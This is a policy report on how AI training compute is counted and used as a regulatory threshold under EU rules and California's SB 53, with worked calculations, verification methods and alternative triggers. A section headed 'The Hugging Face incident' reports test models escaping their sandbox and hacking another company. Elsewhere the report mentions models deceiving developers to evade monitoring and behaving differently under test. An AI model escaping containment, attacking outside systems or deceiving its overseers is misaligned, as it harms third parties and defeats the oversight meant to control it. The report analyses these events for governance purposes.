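Every version of the count includes pre-training compute. Whether to include later training is less obvious, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against it for three reasons. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's performance, describe only pre-training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep recalculating the total.

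The second reason is weaker than it once was. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The EU and California both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

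Reinforcement learning also makes the earlier formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, less reliable, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depended on the model's state when they were played and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

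The study applies the same test to other activities. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material tied to that model's current state. It doesn't count if it produces something a developer could reuse to train other models. Generating ordinary synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, therefore adds nothing to the count, just as having people write a dataset adds nothing. Another reason for this exclusion, according to the study, is that nobody can easily tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or how much text was discarded in producing them.

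The European Commission takes a broader view that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the synthetic data is not public, they must count the compute used to generate it, including samples they rejected. Public synthetic data is exempt, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, so the Commission's rule fits the law better than the recommendation from Erben and colleagues, who acknowledge that theirs conflicts with that passage.

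| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count if other models could use the data | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Do not count | Do not count | Not mentioned |
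| Training a separate "teacher" or scoring model | Does not count | Usually does not count | Not mentioned |

Both European documents exclude failed runs, which can use a lot of compute, on the grounds that developers learn from them but the runs don't change the final model. The Commission also excludes safety testing, which avoids penalising developers for doing more of it. Both documents count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

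Training compute is harder to count when a model is built from other models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the new model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component model, here 10²⁵ FLOP, because joining models does not add their abilities together. They concede that this approach could let developers hide compute and that regulators may need to revisit it.

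The Commission uses the broad count only for the 10²⁵ threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, it counts only the compute that directly updates the weights, so a single model can have two correct compute figures under the same guidelines.

### A worked example

Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, all active on every token, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

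This is above the European threshold and less than a fifth of the Californian one, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, but SB 53 would not apply.

The other common method starts from the hardware and reverses the earlier calculation of how many chips a run needs. If the developer used 5,200 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 5,200 × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, which is again about 1.8 × 10²⁵. Real estimates rarely agree this closely. Among 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

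The European Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For this model, that means a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.3 × 10²⁵, all above the threshold. If the estimate were between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could fall on either side.

Later training adds to the total. If post-training took 20% of the whole budget, as estimated for DeepSeek R1, the total would rise to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach California's threshold, later training would have to use 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the original run.

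A model half that size, with 10¹¹ parameters, trained on the same number of tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Suppose a tenth of the tokens came from a private synthetic dataset, written by a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, and the developer kept one sample in ten. The larger model would then have generated 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens at 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP each, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all. The Commission's method includes this compute, which brings the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold, while the method of Erben and colleagues leaves the total at 9 × 10²⁴. The same model can therefore fall on either side of a legal threshold if the law doesn't specify how to count compute.

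### Changing someone else's model

Many companies start from an existing model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model above, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or training on about 5 trillion more tokens.

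If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. If the original developer does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to its total.

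The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. The rule's weak point is that a company could greatly change what a model can do, and perhaps how dangerous it is, with further training that stays far below a third. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

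American lawmakers have handled modified models differently. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. SB 53 sets no separate threshold for companies that modify a model. It counts later training toward the original run's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not covered.

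### Checking a declared figure

The Commission learns a model's training compute from its developer. The developer's notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer estimated it. Under California's SB 53, a developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10²⁶, and the reports the law requires do not have to include a compute figure.

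Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check a declared figure. The simplest is to require both calculations, one from the hardware and one from the parameters and tokens, and compare them. They would then use the geometric mean of the two as the official figure. An annex to their study gives the harmonic mean instead, but the two means differ by less than 2% when the estimates are 40% apart. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used. EU law already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use and to supply this on request, though some providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt.

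The comparison can expose only large errors. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten. If the developer in the worked example declared half its true compute, the mismatch alone would not prove that it had underreported. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so a consistent set of false figures would pass.

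Records from a cloud company would be more independent. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Running at peak speed for 100 days, 5,200 H100s could perform at most about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The records would therefore show that the customer could have crossed the European threshold, but not that it did. They are less useful when the developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where European law is harder to enforce. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to support their own declarations.

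Models trained with more compute tend to score better, so a regulator could also reasonably investigate a developer whose model scores much higher than its declared compute would predict. But a clever training method would produce the same pattern as a false declaration, so such a score is a poor basis for a penalty.

Employees may be the best source, since they know which training runs their company carried out. EU whistleblower rules apply to breaches of the AI Act. SB 53's own protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineers who run the cluster. California's general whistleblower law still applies to those engineers.

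The most reliable check would be to have the chips log their own work in a form that inspectors could verify. Erben and colleagues say this technology does not yet exist and that a full system would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

All these methods work better when the regulator has a declaration to test. If a developer never reports a run, the regulator must first discover that it took place, which requires knowing who has enough chips to attempt one.

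For now, both the European and the Californian rules depend on developers counting their compute honestly. This is a smaller problem for the largest models than for those near a threshold. A developer that had used 10²⁷ FLOP would have to understate its total a hundredfold to fall below the European threshold, and even a rough comparison with its hardware should reveal that. A developer that had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to understate its total by less than a fifth, which is within the margin of error that the Commission allows.

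## Does training compute track risk?

Even a perfectly honest count of training compute is useful only if it picks out the models that most need examining. The case for relying on it combines four claims:

- Models trained with more compute are more capable.
- More capable models are more dangerous.
- Only a few developers can afford to cross a high threshold.
- A developer knows its total before training ends.

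Lawmakers often treat some of these claims as one. The California State Assembly, in a committee analysis of SB 53, said the bill targeted developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", as though power and expense always went together. They nearly did in 2023, but by the end of 2026 the link between compute and capability had weakened considerably, and the other three claims also needed qualifying.

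### More compute, better models

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the finding behind the first claim. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

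Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however long training went on, and *A* and *B* are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer splits its compute well between parameters and data, these values imply that the loss above *E* shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so ten times as much compute removes about 30% of it.

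That return is dependable, but it applies to one training method at a time. With a better method, a developer reaches the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

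President Biden's executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023. If the eight-month halving has continued in the three years since, a result that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need about 4 × 10²⁴ now, below even the European threshold. The confidence interval gives a range from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵. This extrapolates from older models, and Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. Still, a fixed number of FLOP clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability.

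DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, yet its estimated training compute was below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a fifth for later training brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴.

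Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that fix a threshold in advance will probably choose badly. Her evidence included small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters.

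Hooker's example of Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the models' sizes suggest, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Based on the published token counts, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴, a difference of about fivefold. Hooker's conclusion still holds, because a fivefold gain in efficiency within a year is a problem for a law that takes years to amend.

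One reply to the efficiency objection seems partly right. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms let more developers reach an existing capability, but also let the developers with the most compute go further. On this view, those developers usually reach dangerous new capabilities first, so a government that watches them gets some warning before the capabilities spread. This supports using compute to decide where to look first, but it gives no reason to think that a model below the threshold is safe. It also assumes that the developers with the most compute are the most capable.

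### Compute that the total misses or misweighs

Lawmakers could lower the threshold from time to time to account for better algorithms. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, argues that this would probably not be enough, because training now involves more stages and developers get very different returns from each. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute. The article identifies three problems that have grown since then.

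A FLOP spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP spent on pre-training. In reasoning training, a developer teaches an existing model to work through problems at length, largely by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Epoch AI guesses that o1 started from GPT-4o and that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. However, o1-high also uses more compute on each answer, so the gain does not come from training alone.

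A cleaner example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so an overseer looking only at total compute would have seen a rise of about 20% and might reasonably have expected a slightly better model.

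Another problem is that some or all counting rules leave out certain work that contributes to a model's abilities. The clearest example is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance but took only about 3% as much compute to train. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models in a similar way from a larger one called Behemoth. Most rules count the student's training and ignore the teacher's, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher.

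The same article gives two more examples. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from synthetic text, and generating that text took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which the article calls an extreme case. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lawmakers could add this compute to the count, as the European Commission does with private synthetic data, but a fuller total would still treat every FLOP as equally useful.

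The remaining problem is that a model can become more capable after training without any increase in its training compute. People mostly use models through products that include tools, such as web search or a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. OpenAI's o3 also did much better with tools than without them.

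### More compute for each answer

A developer or user can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute for each answer, which is called inference scaling. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt.

OpenAI's o3 showed how much a model's performance can improve when it uses more compute to run, with no change in training compute. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, tried an early version of o3 at two settings. It scored 75.7% at the lower-compute setting and 87.5% at the other, which used about 172 times as much compute. The gain of about 12 percentage points was substantial, but it also shows how much extra compute it can take to make up for weaker training in this way.

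In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of this extra compute. If developers use it when customers run the model, a training threshold misses part of what makes the model capable. The most capable uses would also be expensive, which would limit how many people could afford them at first. Developers can instead use the compute during training, for example by having a model reason at length and then training it to reach the same answers more directly. This makes the model stronger for everyone who uses it. A careful counting rule can include the extra compute used in training, but covering the compute used to serve customers requires a rule about inference itself, such as one that applies to serving clusters.

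Training compute still tracks capability to some extent. Reasoning training works best on a strong base model, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. Compute is probably a good enough guide to distinguish a model trained with 10²² FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, but it is much less reliable within the factor of ten or so where the legal thresholds fall.

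### Anthropic's figures for 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so until December 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess how far the leading models were from 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than that. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a report of his statement by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

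McCandlish later clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training, according to a forum user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by counting only pre-training. McCandlish was referring to most models and gave no figures for individual ones. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10²⁶ and several versions of Opus were below it.

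This is the strongest evidence so far against a single threshold at 10²⁶. Earlier objections concerned small models that were good for their size, or models that caught up with the leaders later. Here a leading developer advanced the frontier with models that American lawmakers' definition of "frontier model" would leave out. This also weakens the assumption behind Pilz and colleagues' argument that a company must make the largest training run to be the first to reach a new capability.

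Under SB 53, a single Claude model above 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to give Anthropic company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety framework. But the duties to report on each new model and to report incidents cover only frontier models, meaning those above 10²⁶ FLOP. A strong model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore fall outside both, though it would be well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

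McCandlish expects the problem to grow because capabilities could advance faster, without much larger training runs, as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. He wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, though he still regards compute as an important input. He presents the disclosure as going against Anthropic's commercial interest because it gives competitors useful information and supports a lower threshold. He thinks that threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

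### Capability is only part of the danger

A model that cannot write working code cannot carry out a sophisticated hack, so greater capability makes some kinds of harm possible. The likelihood of that harm also depends on who uses the model, what it can access, what it tends to do when nobody is directing it, and how well its developer contains it. A company can change any of these without changing the amount of compute used to train the model.

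Specialised models are an exception to any ranking of risk by compute. A small model trained on the right data may be more useful for designing a pathogen than a general chatbot trained with a thousand times as much compute. The Biden order therefore set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

The California Legislature also acknowledged, in SB 53's findings, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The choice of threshold therefore depends on which models the law is meant to cover. A threshold meant to cover models with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, should fall as algorithms improve. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day should rise as the largest training runs grow, so one number cannot serve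 both purposes for long.

There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on frontier models. Nobody has had time to prepare for an ability that has just appeared, but software companies, hospitals and police may have adapted by the time a cheaper model can match it. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix software flaws, and a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software patch.

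### How many developers cross the line

A high threshold exempts small companies only while large training runs remain expensive. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Both figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, and both fall as faster chips arrive.

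Epoch AI has projected roughly 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that examines each model individually would have far more work with 200 models than with 30. The law firm Orrick warned of such "scope creep" in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and noted that SB 53's annual review of its definitions is meant to deal with it.

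These are counts of models, however, and one developer can release many. Two hundred models from fifteen companies would be manageable under a law that mostly regulates companies, as SB 53 does with its safety frameworks, but the same number from a hundred companies would require a much bigger regulator. SB 53's revenue test also exempts small firms from its heaviest duties, no matter how many of them train models above 10²⁶ operations.

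Anthropic's disclosure also complicates the projection, which depends on estimates of how much compute the leading developers use. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. If other companies also use less than people assume, fewer models will cross 10²⁶, and they will cross it later. The threshold would then still cover few models, but it would pick out the developers that used the most compute and miss equally strong models from more efficient ones. Over the next few years, it could easily cover some unremarkable models while missing some of the best.

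### Knowing the total in advance

Training compute has a clear practical advantage over most alternatives because developers can estimate it before a large run begins. Epoch AI criticizes the measure but counts this among its strengths, along with the fact that the figure can be audited afterwards and compared across companies.

Forecasting is becoming harder as the training done after pre-training uses more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast cannot last, but if reasoning training started at a tenth of pre-training compute, a single tenfold increase would make the two equal.

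A developer might use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and plan to use another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, which would keep the model below California's threshold. If the results were still improving, the developer could double its reinforcement learning and reach exactly 10²⁶, and any further training would put the model over the threshold. By the time the developer learned that the law applied, the model would be nearly finished and perhaps already in use inside the company. SB 53 also covers developers that *intend* to use more than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer's intentions can change within weeks.

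A regulator who learns a model's training compute early knows that a large model is coming, but can tell little about what it will be able to do until it is tested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, though no rule required it to.

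*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules, but the law's text suggests that this is at most half of the explanation.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

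- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

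All four require a frontier model, so the compute threshold could have excluded the incident if both models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's competitors and the public do not know whether the models were below that threshold. McCandlish says that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, which makes his explanation difficult to confirm.

The definition of harm would have been a separate obstacle even if both models had been far above the threshold. Reports of the hack describe a break-in at another company, with nobody killed or injured and damage far below the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic. That rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth comes closest, but officials would have to conclude that the models had deceived OpenAI, that the test was not designed to bring out such behaviour, and that the episode showed a materially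 higher risk of catastrophe, and an escape from a sandbox could fail any of these conditions.

So a lower compute threshold alone would probably not have required OpenAI to file a report. SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, used the same 10²⁶ figure, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but defined safety incidents more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Officials could have argued that the Hugging Face hack met that definition, provided the models were large enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that California should have kept the earlier one.

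OpenAI's proposal also points to the definition. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to watch for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law, and Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes.

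The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November. The complaint alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can assign blame, but it is a slow way for officials to learn about a dangerous model, whereas under a reporting duty they are supposed to find out within days.

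Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 (2026) in September, citing AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Experts he convened then advised on recommendations, which his office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, baseline standards for all AI companies, and state authority to order a dangerous model shut down. The reporting proposal more directly addresses the gap that the hack exposed than any change to the FLOP threshold would.

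### What could replace or supplement 10²⁶

The California Department of Technology must finish its first review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, and the law requires it to favour simple definitions that can be determined early and that outsiders can verify. It must also adopt any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its 10²⁶ threshold, California would have a reason to keep that threshold, which one leading developer now considers too high. The department stopped taking public comments for this review at the start of June, nearly two months before the Hugging Face hack and six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

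In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's oversight for years. The main options differ quite a lot in how well they meet the law's own criteria.

| Trigger | Early | Simple | Verifiable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
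| 10²⁶ FLOP | Usually, but later training can change the result | Fairly | Only roughly |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, for large developers only | Usually | Fairly, with two tests | Roughly for compute, well for revenue |
| Revenue alone | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes, where accounts are public or audited |
| Spending on AI research | Yes, from budgets | No, because someone must define AI research | Only with an audit |
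| A fraction of the largest training run | Only if a regulator publishes the figure in advance | No | Poorly, while companies keep their compute secret |
| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |

Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The lower threshold would match the European one, so companies could use many of the same records to comply with both rules. It would also make the strongest models easier to check, because a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to underreport its compute by a factor of eight to avoid the rule.

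David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, objects that the lower threshold would cover start-ups. His objection is reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁵ with no other test, because such a training run might cost only $14 million in chip rental. But Anthropic's recommendation is limited to large developers. With a revenue test like the $500 million in SB 53, a start-up could train a 10²⁵ model and still be exempt. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers later dropped or lowered the revenue test, or if large customers began to expect the same paperwork from every supplier.

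A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also misclassifies models in both directions. It covers Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is now far behind the frontier, but not DeepSeek's R1, which is better at reasoning and used about a tenth as much compute. With a lower threshold, a rule would miss fewer dangerous models, but compute would be no better a measure of danger.

A rule can instead apply to companies based on their revenue or research spending, whatever the size of their individual models. This suits risks such as poor security or uncontrolled internal use, which depend more on how a company works than on any one training run. Under such a rule, the training compute of OpenAI's two escaped models would not have affected whether the company was covered.

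Revenue is the easiest figure to check, but some companies take a long time to earn any. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests a test based on research spending, with a threshold on the order of $1 billion a year. That would cover a rich company with no sales. The test would be hard to apply, though, because a large company could classify some of its AI work as product development or general computing.

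A ballot measure described by California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would create a state AI safety commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined by substantial AI research in California and by tests of scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before SB 53, expressed scepticism about general company-size tests. It described compute as the best available cost-based threshold and recommended combining it with other measures. A test of size alone would cover a retailer or bank with large revenues and an unremarkable model, so a company-level rule also needs to test whether the company does advanced AI work.

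Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the technology does. One version would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year. The moving threshold would therefore solve the problem of growing numbers and let a regulator plan its staffing.

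Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would do nothing about capable models trained with less compute, and might make the problem worse. If one company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ for everybody, however capable the models below it had become. Each company's legal duties would then depend on what its competitors spent. The European Commission or a California agency could publish a fixed figure every year, which would at least let developers plan, but the agency would need reliable compute data from companies that prefer to keep it secret.

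Capability testing comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and it covers efficient models, distilled models and models with tools. But it comes late. The Hugging Face hack happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models, so a duty triggered only by the results would have started after the danger did. Developers can repeat tests during training, but each round takes time, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. California has begun to create a supply of examiners. In September, it enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

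Pre-training loss might provide an earlier signal. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's loss figures. He suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown R1-Zero's jump from 10% to 71%. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable.

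Revenue alone does well on all three criteria, but it doesn't measure a company's AI work and misses rich start-ups that have no sales. The other options are more informative but harder to apply or check, so combining measures makes more sense than looking for a single replacement. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a revenue test would identify most of the relevant companies early, a research-spending test could add well-funded companies with little revenue, and evaluations could then determine how much scrutiny each model needs. Incident reporting should probably not depend on model size, because an escape or a break-in is itself evidence of danger, and the affected organisation can report it without knowing how many FLOP went into the model.

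## Thresholds on the capacity of data centres

A capacity threshold covers every cluster or data centre that can calculate faster than the rate lawmakers set, whatever its owner intends to run on it. It therefore applies earlier than a training-compute threshold, which covers nobody until a developer at least plans a large training run.

The limit is a rate, in FLOP/s or a similar unit. It shows how large a training run a cluster could complete in a given time, but not whether its chips are used for training.

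A capacity threshold applies regardless of what the chips do, so a single rule covers both training and inference, which run on the same hardware. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, but a capacity threshold would almost certainly cover the site the company agreed to rent from xAI, however efficiently it trains its models. The drawback is that it would also cover large machines that have nothing to do with frontier models.

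### The cluster definition of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a capacity threshold as well as its better-known training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large enough cluster had to tell the federal government that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster was large enough if it met all of these conditions:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
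- Networking of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum speed was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The networking condition distinguishes a cluster from a building that contains many chips without fast connections between them. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so chips with slow connections spend most of their time waiting.

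At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a data centre would have needed 100,000 chips to meet the capacity condition, drawing roughly 140 megawatts. But the order did not specify a number format. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an owner who measured capacity in that format would have met the condition with 50,000 chips.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly on the line would reach the order's training threshold in about a month:

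10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days.

The cluster threshold identified places where somebody could train a frontier model quickly, but smaller clusters can also train one if given more time. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier worked example have a capacity of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a third of the threshold, and they finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. Under the order, the developer would have had to report that training run, but the owner would not have had to report the hardware.

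These figures were provisional, pending technical definitions from the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a lasting rule. It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The higher speed would probably have excluded more of the ordinary equipment in data centres while still covering many AI servers, which often give each GPU a 400 Gbit/s connection.

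Companies would have had to report every quarter and include their plans for the following six months. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter. BIS had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

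### The remote-access rule of November 2026

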